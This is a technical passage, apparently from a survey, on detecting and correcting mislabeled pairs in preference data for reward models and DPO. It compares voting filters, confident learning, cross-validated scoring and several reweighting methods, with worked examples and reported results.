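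Wang and colleagues list having to train ten reward models as a limitation of their method, and using existing models avoids this. The committee still has to score every pair, and someone should check what data its models were trained on. Public reward models are often trained on popular preference datasets, and a model already trained on the target pairs is not really independent of them.

### Majority or unanimous votes

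A vote can flag a pair when more than half of the models contradict its label, or only when all of them do. The two rules give very different results even in the simplest case. Suppose each of five models wrongly contradicts 20% of the correct labels and fails to contradict 30% of the wrong ones, and the models err independently.

| Rule | Correct labels flagged | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|
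| One model | 20% | 30% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 16% |
| All five | 0.03% | 83% |

A rule that flags a pair only when all M models disagree with its label flags 0.2^M of the correct labels and misses 1 − 0.7^M of the wrong ones. With more models, the rule flags fewer correct labels but misses more wrong ones. Under a majority vote, adding models reduces both kinds of error, as long as each model is right more often than not and the models' errors are independent.

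Brodley and Friedl (2011) measured this trade-off in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, which first appeared in 1999. They deliberately mislabeled some examples in five datasets, including satellite measurements of land cover, credit applications and records of bush fires. A decision tree, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a linear classifier then voted on whether each example was mislabeled.

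The credit data are the closest to preference pairs because they have only two possible labels. These are the results with 20% of the labels flipped. The last column is calculated from the other two, with only the deliberate flips counted as errors.

| Rule | Correct labels flagged | Wrong labels missed | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier alone | 20% | 30% | 47% |
| Majority of three | 25% | 32% | 40% |
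| All three | 7% | 59% | 59% |

Requiring a unanimous vote kept most of the good data and left more than half of the errors in place, as the theory predicts. The majority vote, however, did slightly worse than the linear classifier alone. The linear classifier was the most accurate of the three on this dataset, so the other two could outvote it when it was right.

The errors were also far from independent. If each algorithm had independently flagged a quarter of the correct labels, less than 2% of those labels would have been flagged by all three, but 7% were. These three algorithms were unrelated. Errors should overlap much more among reward models that differ only in the order of their data, so a unanimous vote of ten such models is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

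Brodley and Friedl recommend a majority vote when data are plentiful and unanimity when they are scarce. In their experiments, leaving errors in usually hurt the final classifier more than losing good examples did. Majority vote also did better than unanimous vote for removing preference pairs in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

Both rules can flag records as mislabeled just because their labels are hard to predict, as happened with the bush-fire data. Most of those records describe days without a fire, and the rest grade fires by severity. Before Brodley and Friedl had added any errors, the majority filter removed about 95% of the records of days with fires, and the unanimous filter flagged almost all of them too. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the measurements could not predict severity, or that the human grades were too subjective. Preference data also contain pairs whose labels are hard to predict,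 such as those on rare topics or questions of taste, so it makes sense to count how many pairs a filter removes from each category before accepting its list.

Neither voting rule is designed to find pairs whose responses are equally bad. Yeh and Li found that their committee and a single GPT-4o judge mostly differed on pairs with responses of similar quality, including some in which both were harmful. They argue that a single judge keeps about half of these pairs, while the committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But under their rule, the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge, because if six models each choose at random, at least four contradict the label only 34% of the time. Catching these pairs requires a rule that flags mixed votes or a separate check of response quality.

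### Scoring pairs that the models have already seen

Wang and colleagues trained their ten models on the same pairs the models later scored, which biases the scores toward the recorded labels.

Wang and colleagues report training their reward models for a single pass through the data, so the bias is probably modest. Training and validation accuracy rose almost together during the first epoch. An ordinary reward model in their experiments matched about 70% of the validation labels, so it contradicted about 30% of pairs it had not seen. That is close to the 25% of training pairs with a negative mean. In later epochs, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy stalled or fell, a sign of memorization.

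Shuffling the data probably helps a little too. A model's most recent updates tend to influence its scores most, so a pair gets a higher margin in a run where it comes last. Averaging over ten different orders removes most of this effect from the mean margin, though the effect may add to the spread.

Brodley and Friedl avoided the bias altogether by dividing each dataset into four parts, training on three, scoring the fourth, and rotating until every example had a held-out score. Wang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 also used held-out scores, because they ran it on the validation set. But they chose which pairs to flip by their training-set scores, so the validation agreement figures don't carry over exactly to the flipped pairs.

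## Confident learning with held-out predictions

Held-out scores avoid the bias toward recorded labels that comes from scoring a model's own training pairs. The bias arises because every update on a pair raises that pair's own margin. With gradient descent and a small step size η, one update changes it by about

η · (1 − P) · |∇m|²

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the model's parameters. The change is never negative, whether the recorded label is right or wrong. Because of the factor 1 − P, the bias tends to be worst for pairs whose labels the model contradicts, which are the ones that a filter is supposed to find.

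More passes through the data make this worse. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes reward models whose performance collapsed in a second epoch. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), Okabe, Kishida and colleagues trained a reward model on experts' comparisons of crystals. The model fitted its training pairs almost perfectly, and scoring those same pairs underestimated the share of flipped labels.

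### Held-out scores from cross-validation

The rotation that Brodley and Friedl used, with four parts, is called k-fold cross-validation, where k is the number of parts. With five parts, each model trains on 80% of the data, so the total cost is about four ordinary training runs plus the scoring. (Selective DPO also relies on held-out scores, but uses them to measure how difficult a pair is.)

Related pairs should stay in the same fold. Pairs from one conversation share much of their text, and pairs from one ranking share responses. If an annotator misjudged one of the ranked responses, a model can learn that mistake from some of the pairs and repeat it on the others. Okabe and colleagues kept all votes on the same comparison together for this reason. They also stopped training at the same epoch in every fold, because the best epoch on validation data differed from fold to fold.

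Cross-validation only prevents a model from memorizing the label it is about to score. All k models still learn the annotators' habitual mistakes.

The share of held-out labels that a model contradicts also depends heavily on the model. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 labeled pairs to train small classifiers on a language model's internal activations. On HH-RLHF, these classifiers matched only 57 to 62% of held-out labels. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that this is close to the limit set by human agreement, which they put at 63%. But Wang and colleagues' ordinary reward model matched about 70%, so the classifiers probably caused roughly ten points of the disagreement.

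### Thresholds, counts and ranking

Confident learning is a method for separating label errors from model errors. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed it in *Confident Learning* for datasets with several classes, such as photographs of animals. It needs only the recorded labels and a held-out probability for each class.

1. **Thresholds.** The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the model gives to images labeled "dog". Every class has its own threshold.
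2. **Counts.** An image counts as a confident dog if its probability of "dog" reaches the dog threshold. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, the most probable one wins. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out. The results go into a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each confident class.
3. **Noise rate.** The method scales each row to match the number of images with that label. The share of the scaled table that lies off the diagonal is the estimated noise rate.
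4. **Ranking.** The images counted off the diagonal are the likely errors. Northcutt and colleagues recommend sorting them by the probability of the recorded label minus that of the most probable other label.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". An image labeled "fox" with a dog probability of 0.85 counts as a likely error. At 0.7, it would count toward neither class, although the model still favors "dog". Separate thresholds help when a model is more confident about some classes than others.

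Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with known errors. With 20% of labels wrong, it found 86 to 88% of the errors, and 67 to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they checked 500 flagged images by hand and found a problem with 58%. Some of these problems were images that fit several classes or classes that overlap, rather than plain errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match well with the ones that people recognize.

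### Applying the method to preference pairs

Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first. Every pair is then labeled "first", which leaves no pairs from which to compute a threshold for "second". The order must therefore be random, or at least independent of the label.

The method then reduces to a simple rule. We derive it below from Northcutt and colleagues' definitions, since their paper does not cover preference pairs.

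1. Let P be the held-out probability of the recorded label. A reward model that scores each response separately is symmetric, so changing the order of the responses does not change P.
2. The threshold for "first" is the mean of P over pairs labeled "first", and the threshold for "second" is the mean over the rest. Random ordering splits the dataset by coin toss, so both thresholds have the same expected value: the mean of P over all pairs. Call it t.
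3. The opposite label has probability 1 − P. If t is above ½, the method counts a pair as confidently right when P ≥ t and flags it when 1 − P ≥ t, or P ≤ 1 − t.
4. Since P = sigmoid(m), the method flags a pair when m ≤ −log(t / (1 − t)).

In a large dataset, the estimated noise rate is F / (F + R), where F is the number of pairs the method flags and R is the number it counts as confidently right. Entering every pair twice, once in each order, makes the two thresholds exactly equal and removes the effect of chance.

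For pairs, Northcutt and colleagues' ranking also simplifies to ordering the flagged items by their held-out margins. Confident learning adds a cutoff and an estimate of the noise rate to an ordinary margin ranking.

Separate thresholds are still useful with a language model judge that reads both responses together, because it may favor whichever comes first. Its thresholds for "first" and "second" would then differ, which would partly correct for this bias.

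For ten pairs with an average P of 0.64, the flagging threshold is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which corresponds to a margin of about −0.58.

| Held-out probability of the recorded label | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 | confidently right |
| 0.55, 0.40 | not counted |
| 0.25, 0.10 | flagged |

The method flags two pairs and counts six as confidently correct, so the estimated noise rate is 2 / 8 = 25%. It does not flag the pair at 0.40, although the model's prediction differs from the label. A threshold at a margin of zero would have flagged that pair too.

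The 25% estimate is higher than the 20% of pairs flagged because it assumes that errors are as common among the uncounted pairs as among the counted pairs. One of Northcutt and colleagues' variants removes the estimated number of errors, starting with the pairs that have the lowest probabilities. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs with the same proportions, it would remove 250: all 200 flagged pairs and half of the 100 pairs at 0.40.

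### What the method assumes

The first assumption is that the probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, so labels with a held-out probability of 0.8 match the recorded labels about 80% of the time. Confident learning tolerates some miscalibration. For example, if a model shrinks every probability toward 0.5 by the same factor, the threshold shrinks too, and the flags stay the same.

Stretched margins, a common form of overconfidence, change the result. Doubling every margin in the example would keep the pairs in the same order but raise the average P to 0.67. The pair at 0.40 would drop to 0.31, below the new cut of 0.33. The method would then flag three pairs and estimate a noise rate of 33%. Checking calibration on a small set of carefully relabeled pairs is therefore worthwhile before relying on the cut.

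*CAMEL* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-14B judged pairs from three preference datasets, its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. This is some evidence for ranking pairs by confidence, but the probabilities themselves could still be wrong.

The second assumption, which Gui and colleagues' proof also needs, is that errors depend only on the correct class. This is plausible for photographs, where a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". But in randomly ordered pairs, the class only records whether the better response came first, so the assumption means that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label.

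Preference data don't fit this well, because errors are more common on close calls. *Peering Through Preferences* found that annotators' votes favored one response less strongly on pairs with inconsistent feedback (0.36) than on the others (0.50). *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rejects a single flip rate for this reason and estimates one for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is, and their reward margin. Wang and colleagues tried traditional methods for noisy labels and judged them a poor fit for preference data because most ignore differences between individual examples, but they give no figures.

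Unequal error rates can make the estimate badly wrong even when the model is perfect. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 5% of their labels wrong, and half are difficult, with 40% wrong. An ideal model gives the recorded labels probabilities of 0.95 or 0.05 on the easy pairs and 0.60 or 0.40 on the difficult ones. These probabilities average 0.71, so the method flags the errors among the easy pairs but counts none of the difficult pairs. It estimates a noise rate of 5%, when the true rate is 22.5%, and finds only one error in nine.

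Confident learning also assumes that every example has one correct label. When Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews, they removed the two-star and four-star reviews, because these are hard to tell from one-star and five-star reviews and could inflate the error count. Near ties and differences of taste cause the same difficulty in preference data. If 80% of annotators prefer one response in every pair and 20% prefer the other, the estimated noise rate with a perfect model is 20%, though nobody made a mistake.

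### Tests on preference data

There are few direct tests of confident learning on preference data. The company behind the confident learning software has run the commercial version on HH-RLHF. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, show two of the errors it found. In one, a user asks how to make a piñata, and the response labeled as preferred only explains what a piñata is. They say the dataset has many more such errors, but they don't report a noise rate or what share of the flagged pairs are actually mislabeled.

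Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking step with known errors in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favor the longer response. In a second set of the same size, they flipped 4.2% to favor the more sycophantic response. They then ranked the pairs by the model's probability for the recorded label and, separately, by influence functions, which estimate how much each training pair raises the loss on a trusted set of pairs.

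Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen flipped pair as more suspect than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking method | Length flips | Sycophancy flips |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |

Catching 80% of the length flips by ranking pairs by probability meant also flagging 64% of the unflipped pairs. Only about 8% of the flagged pairs were flipped, which is barely better than choosing pairs at random.

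This result probably underrates confident learning, because the scores were not held out but came from a model that had trained on the same pairs for four epochs. HH-RLHF also has its own errors. When people checked 100 random pairs from the original data, they judged 13 mislabeled and 18 tied. If the training set was similar, it contained about twice as many original errors as length flips, and the test counted any original errors that a method found as false alarms.

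Influence functions had an advantage too, since their trusted pairs were chosen to expose the bias in question. When the trusted pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, their score fell to 0.620, about the same as ranking by probability. On the original data, people judged that 47 of the 100 pairs influence functions ranked most suspect were mislabeled.

The closest test with held-out scores comes from Okabe and colleagues. They used five-fold cross-validation and fitted a single flip rate for the whole dataset instead of counting confident pairs. To check the method, they took 2,714 comparisons of crystals, labeled using a computed score, and flipped a known share of the labels at random. They then examined the most suspect comparisons, as many as the estimated flip rate implied. The flag precision in the last column follows from how much more common flipped labels were among these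 than in a random selection.

| Labels flipped | Estimated flip rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | – |
| 5% | 3.5% | about 33% |
| 10% | 9.5% | about 34% |
| 20% | 27.8% | about 38% |

The estimated error rates were roughly right, but around two thirds of the flagged labels were correct. When 10% of the labels were flipped, the level at which the estimated rate was most accurate, the method flagged only about a third of the flipped labels. The flips were random and the labels had a definite right answer, which makes errors easier to find than in human preferences between AI responses.

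The results depended heavily on the quality of the margins. When Okabe and colleagues repeated the calculation with a rougher margin, of a kind used to apply DPO to image generators, they estimated a flip rate of 21% for data with no flipped labels. The calculation also gave 193 correct labels a probability above 95% of being wrong.

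## Giving suspect pairs less weight

In Okabe and colleagues' test, about two thirds of the flagged labels were correct, so removing every flagged pair would have discarded more correct labels than wrong ones. Giving those pairs less weight in training is less drastic. The gradient of the ordinary loss shows why some correction is needed.

### How strongly each pair pushes

Under the ordinary loss, a pair pushes its own margin up with a strength of 1 − P. This strength is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at a margin of −3, so suspect pairs have the most influence on the model unless they are given less weight.

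Suppose a model has learned a margin of 3 in favor of the better response on each of 100 similar pairs, and 10 of the labels are flipped. The 90 correct pairs push the margin up with a total strength of 4.3 and the 10 flipped pairs push it down with 9.5, so a tenth of the data accounts for more than two thirds of the total push. Training then lowers the margin until the two balance at about 2.2, where P is 0.9, so the model still prefers the better response but less strongly. Flips that follow a pattern do more harm because they can outnumber the correct labels on some kinds of pairs and reverse the preference there.

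The simplest method is to multiply each pair's loss by P, the model's own probability for the recorded label. The pair's influence on training then becomes P(1 − P), which is highest at a margin of 0 and falls to about 0.05 at margins of −3 and 3. However, a hard pair with a correct label loses as much influence as a flipped one. More elaborate methods differ in how they set the weight, and in whether a low weight can only remove a pair's influence or can also reverse its label.

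### One reliability per annotator

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, set the weight with Bayes' rule. Each annotator has a reliability η, the share of their labels that are correct. The probability that one particular label is correct is then

w = ηP / (ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P))

The loss on the pair is w times the ordinary loss plus 1 − w times the loss for the flipped label. After each batch, the program moves each annotator's η toward the average w of their pairs. This alternation between estimating hidden facts (here, which labels are correct) and refitting the model is called expectation-maximization.

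The push on a pair works out to w − P. For an annotator with η = 0.9:

| Margin | Ordinary push | w | RE-PO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Labels that mildly contradict the model still affect training strongly, while those that contradict it extremely have almost no effect. Whenever η is above ½, w is greater than P, so training still moves toward the given label. The formula therefore does not support Cao and colleagues' claim that a very low w turns training toward the opposite label. RE-PO can nearly ignore a pair with a very low w, but it reverses labels only for annotators it estimates to be wrong more often than right.

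RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral 7B model on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% with ordinary DPO to 35.5%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. In this benchmark, a language model compares responses with reference responses. The preference datasets did not identify annotators, so all pairs shared one η. The size of the gain on Mistral depended on starting η at 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates of about 31%, so without tuning this setting, the gain would probably be closer to three points than seven.

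RE-PO also improved the two models by 3.0 and 4.4 points on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. When Cao and colleagues added random errors to the labels, the estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes a perfectly calibrated model, and they warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high weights to wrong labels.

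### One weight per pair

A shared reliability cannot single out one careless click by a good annotator. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives every pair its own weight w on the scale introduced earlier, from 1 (trusted) through ½ (ignored) to 0 (reversed). The earlier formula for the probability of the recorded label can be rewritten as

½ + (w − ½) · m′

where m′ = 2P − 1 is the model's agreement with the label, from −1 to 1. For a given reliability, this produces exactly the same push as RE-PO. At w = 0.9 and a margin of −3, for example, it is again 0.26. Below w = ½ the push changes sign.

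A single label per pair is too little information to determine a weight. If the weights were free, the best fit would set w to 0 for every pair that the model contradicts, so the model would reverse every label it disagreed with. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty for moving away from 1. In terms of u = −log w, which is 0 when w is 1, the penalty is

λu − u² / (2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ² / 2 beyond that

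The penalty starts with a slope of λ, so after a mild contradiction the improvement in fit is smaller than the added penalty and the weight stays at exactly 1. The penalty levels off when the weight falls to exp(−aλ), called the saturation weight, so a complete reversal is possible with a finite penalty.

Margins grow during training, and they grow faster when contradicted pairs get less weight, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs. RW-DPO therefore divides each margin by a measure of the margins' spread (1.4826 times their median distance from the median). Because it does not subtract the average, a negative value still means that the model contradicts the label.

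The full procedure is:

1. Train with ordinary DPO, with every weight at 1.
2. Divide each margin by the spread to get z, and compute m′ = tanh(z / 2).
3. Compute the current slope of the penalty, s = λ + log(w) / a, or 0 if this is negative.
4. Set w to 1 if m′ is zero or positive. Otherwise set it to s(1 − m′) / (2|m′|(1 + s)), or to 1 if that is smaller.
5. Train the model with the new weights and the ordinary margins, then return to step 2.

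In practice, one chooses a cut c and sets λ = exp(c) − 1. The first update then lowers a weight only if z is below −c. With c = 1, λ is 1.72. For a pair at z = −2, m′ is −0.76, and since w starts at 1, s equals λ. The new weight is

w = (1.72 × 1.76) / (2 × 0.76 × 2.72) = 0.73

The slope is smaller at this weight, so the next update lowers the weight further. Its final value depends on the saturation weight. The table shows the results for c = 1 with fixed margins.

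| z | After one update | Final weight, saturation at 0.005 | Final weight, saturation at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or higher | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0 |

With the low saturation weight, RW-DPO never reverses a label. With the higher one, it reverses the labels that the model contradicts most strongly.

A weight of 0.71 leaves less than 71% of the ordinary push. A pair with a margin near zero keeps 42%, and a pair at −3 keeps only 6%.

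### Clean, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) replaces the single weight with three shares that add up to 1 and express how far training should treat a pair as clean, flipped or tied. A pair with standardized margin z scores z for clean, −z for flipped and −|z| for tied. The method adjusts these scores with constants and converts them to shares. If the constants favor no state, a pair at z = −2 is 96% flipped, 2% clean and 2% tied, while a pair at z = 0 is one third of each.

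The clean share trains the model on the recorded label, the flipped share trains it on the opposite label, and the tied share pulls the margin toward zero. When no share is much larger than the others, the method stays close to ordinary DPO. Training begins with a short period of ordinary DPO because early margins carry little information.

Unlike RW-DPO, PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin before dividing by the spread. It therefore treats weaker-than-average support for a label as evidence of a flip, even though the model still favors that label, and so is more likely to mistake correct labels for flipped ones.

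Cho and colleagues tested one fixed setting on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO trained on the same data, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The advantage came from two of the four datasets, where PLC-DPO's average win rates were 60.7% and 74.3%, compared with 50.6% and 50.2% on the other two. RE-PO's win rate averaged 49.2% over all 57 combinations, which conflicts with the gains Cao and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models, data and settings, so RE-PO may need more tuning.

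Reversing labels improved results in a smaller test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The full method averaged 59.0%, compared with 51.6% for a version without the flipped state and 53.4% for a version that only lowered weights. Removing the tied state lowered the average only to 57.6%. On MultiPref, the tied state's average share was only slightly higher for pairs that most annotators called a tie (10%) than for pairs on which they all agreed (8%).

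### Simulated flips

Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO on simulated pairs with known true margins. They tuned every method on a validation set with correct labels, which someone cleaning a real dataset may not have.

One simulation flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction. This imitates careless mistakes on easy comparisons. In the table below, trimming means dropping the pairs that the model fits worst, much like small-loss selection.

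| Method | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |

RW-DPO's flags were far more precise than PLC-DPO's, but simple trimming did just as well. When flips could also affect pairs with margins down to 1.5, RW-DPO found 70% of the flips with 83% precision. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a single label gives little information about a close comparison.

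A setting designed for reversal, with a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, was more conservative. It reversed between 27% and 85% of the flips, depending on how clear they were, and 98 to 99% of its reversals were correct. It is therefore the better choice for producing a corrected dataset.

When flips were spread at random over all pairs, RW-DPO reduced the relative error of the fitted parameters from 0.632 to 0.381. Giving every pair the same weight reduced it to 0.385, so individual weights added almost nothing. Most of the improvement was in the size of the margins. Ordinary DPO was almost as accurate on the direction of the parameters, which determines which response scores higher. This fits the earlier calculation, in which random flips shrank the margin without reversing it.

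Flips tied to an irrelevant feature were more harmful. When that feature had a skewed distribution, ordinary DPO learned a direction that was off by an average of 0.591 radians. RW-DPO reduced this error only to 0.566. With 40% of labels flipped, no method recovered the right direction.

### Flips in language model training

The second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. Luo and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, trained for two epochs, and had a reward model compare the resulting models with one trained with DPO on the unflipped data. A win rate of 50% means a model is as good as that reference. One baseline, rDPO, corrects the loss for the overall flip rate, which the researchers supplied.

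| Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO kept its win rate steady as the share of flipped pairs rose from 10% to 30%, while ordinary DPO lost more than eleven points. But it identified flipped pairs poorly, flagging about 30% of them and 11 to 13% of the others. Its precision was 24%, 40% and 50% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, which are also the precisions that random selection would give. The settings also prevented RW-DPO from reversing any pair, because no weight could fall below 0.54.

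Finding flips can hardly account for the whole result. With 30% of labels flipped, removing every flagged pair would still leave a dataset in which 26% are flipped, and ordinary DPO did badly at 20%. The flips that RW-DPO catches are the ones with the strongest push, so weighting them down may help more than this count suggests. Still, other results also suggest that something else is at work:

- RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. UltraFeedback's own errors could explain part of this.
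- With 30% flipped, RW-DPO's model agreed with 61.2% of correct labels on test pairs and ordinary DPO's with 65.3%. The model that wrote better responses, according to the judge, was worse at picking the better of two.
- After one epoch, RW-DPO scored 48.8% with no flips, about what ordinary DPO needed two epochs to reach. Its win rate then did fall as flips increased, to 31.6% at 30%.

One possible explanation is that both methods speed up training. Pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels slow the growth of the margins, and giving them less weight lets the other pairs move the model further from its starting point in the same number of steps. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting enlarges the margins, but did not test whether this raises the win rate.

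### Whether the weights have to find the flips

PLC-DPO's results raise the same doubt. Luo and colleagues measured how much weight each method moved to the opposite label. RW-DPO moved 3 to 5% of the weight on average, and flipped pairs lost 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as unflipped ones. PLC-DPO moved about 11% and treated flipped and unflipped pairs almost identically. Yet the two methods had nearly equal win rates, 54.1% and 54.0%, averaged over the three flip rates.

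If these measurements are right, precise targeting made no difference to the trained model. But Cho and colleagues found much better targeting in their test with 20% of labels flipped, where the average flipped share was 47% for the flipped pairs and 20% for the rest. The timing of the measurements may explain the conflict. Luo and colleagues recorded RW-DPO's weights during training but had to reconstruct PLC-DPO's from the finished model. By then, the model had seen all the wrong labels twice and may have partly memorized them, which would make flipped pairs look clean.

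Even if PLC-DPO's correction was evenly spread between flipped and unflipped pairs, it varied with the margin, so the model trained less strongly on pairs where it disagreed with the label, whether or not the label was wrong. RW-DPO does this too, and this weaker training may be what helps. Label smoothing, which moves the same share of weight to the opposite label on every pair, averaged 36.8% in this experiment, below ordinary DPO's 40.7%.

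A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the mislabeled pairs. Lowering the weights of only the pairs known to be flipped would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding bad labels.

### Learning the weights during training

The methods described so far use a fixed formula to turn margins into weights. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to do this instead. The approach is bilevel, meaning that one optimization runs inside another. The language model learns from the weighted pairs, while the network learns which weights produce a better language model.

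1. The network reads a pair's DPO margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards (the two terms whose difference is the margin), and returns a weight between 0 and 1.
2. The program makes a trial update of the language model with these weights.
3. It translates some prompts into Chinese and back, and checks whether the updated model prefers the same response for the reworded prompt as for the original. Only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident count.
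4. It adjusts the network to raise the weights of pairs whose updates improve this consistency, then makes the real update.

Earlier methods of this kind usually needed a small set of trusted labels for the third step. Using consistency removes that need, but consistency is a weak test of correctness. Translation changes only the prompt, so a model that always scores the longer response higher would be perfectly consistent. Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights can undo the effect of flipped labels, but the proof assumes correct labels in the outer optimization, so it does not cover the consistency test.

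They tested the method with Llama 2 7B on summaries of Reddit posts and on HH-RLHF, again with randomly flipped labels. The table shows the average weights.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Unflipped pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The network's weights separated flipped pairs from the others well on the summaries with 20% flipped, but hardly at all on HH-RLHF with 40% flipped. Against ordinary DPO trained on the same labels, the method won 61 to 62% of comparisons on summaries at every noise level. On HH-RLHF it won 65% with 20% flipped, 74% with 30% and 41% with 40%. Many of the comparisons at 40% were ties, and wins still exceeded losses by 24 points despite the poor separation.

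Multiplying each loss by P, the simple remedy described above, gives much of the benefit without a learned network. Its win rates were 49 to 62% on summaries and 38 to 64% on HH-RLHF. The learned weights did better in five of the six settings, by 2.5 to 12 points. In most settings, they also matched or beat a version that used trusted labels, though Qu and colleagues suggest that their trusted set may have been too small to represent the data.

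### Comparing each label with similar examples

Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM, which outperformed co-teaching in the earlier results, also uses the model's scores for similar responses. It works with ratings of single responses, so it would need to be adapted for preference pairs.

For each batch, the program lists every response twice, once with its recorded rating and once with the rating the model predicts. It then uses optimal transport to match entries across the two lists so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two entries is the distance in meaning between their texts plus the loss between the recorded and the predicted rating.

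Suppose an annotator mistakenly gives a poor response a high rating. The model predicts low ratings for this response and similar ones, so the entry matches those predictions poorly. It also matches the high predictions poorly, because they belong to unrelated texts. Full matching would still match the entry to something, and the model would learn from the mistake. SelectiveRM instead uses partial matching, which leaves a fixed share of the batch unmatched and gives the entries with the worst matches a weight of zero.

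Most of the improvement came from leaving entries out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings, the complete method cut the error from 0.089 to 0.057. Partial matching that ignored the similarity of the texts cut it to 0.062, while full matching with similarity cut it only to 0.072. The method did best with batches of about 512 examples, since smaller batches contain too few similar texts. The matching also adds computation.

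Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train a Qwen 7B model with reinforcement learning. Using SelectiveRM instead of an ordinary reward model raised the model's safety scores on three benchmarks from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.658 to 0.684, and from 0.217 to 0.268. The strongest competing method reached 0.740, 0.671 and 0.255, so SelectiveRM beat it by only about 0.01.

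## Removing or relabeling flagged pairs

A developer can partly trust a pair by giving it a weight between 0 and 1. Anyone who publishes a cleaned dataset or trains with standard software must instead remove each flagged pair, flip its label, or have someone judge it again. The right choice depends mainly on flag precision, the share of flagged pairs that are actually mislabeled.

### How removal and flipping change the error rate

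Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, 20% of them mislabeled, and a filter flags 20,000 pairs with 60% precision. The flagged group contains 12,000 wrong labels and 8,000 right ones. The other 80,000 pairs contain the remaining 8,000 wrong labels.

Removing the flagged pairs leaves 8,000 errors in 80,000 pairs, or 10%. Flipping their labels corrects 12,000 and makes 8,000 correct ones wrong, which leaves 16,000 errors in 100,000 pairs, or 16%.

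For the general case, let e be the noise rate, f the share of pairs that the filter flags, p its precision, and u the error rate among the unflagged pairs. Then

e = f · p + (1 − f) · u

Removal leaves an error rate of u. Flipping leaves

f · (1 − p) + (1 − f) · u = e + f · (1 − 2p)

- Removal lowers the error rate when p is greater than e. The noise rate is a weighted average of p and u, so if p is above it, u must be below it. Any filter that does better than random choice passes this test.
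- Flipping lowers the error rate when p is greater than ½, whatever the noise rate.
- Flipping leaves a lower error rate than removal only when 1 − p is less than u, meaning that the share of false flags is below the error rate among the unflagged pairs. In the example, these are 40% and 10%.

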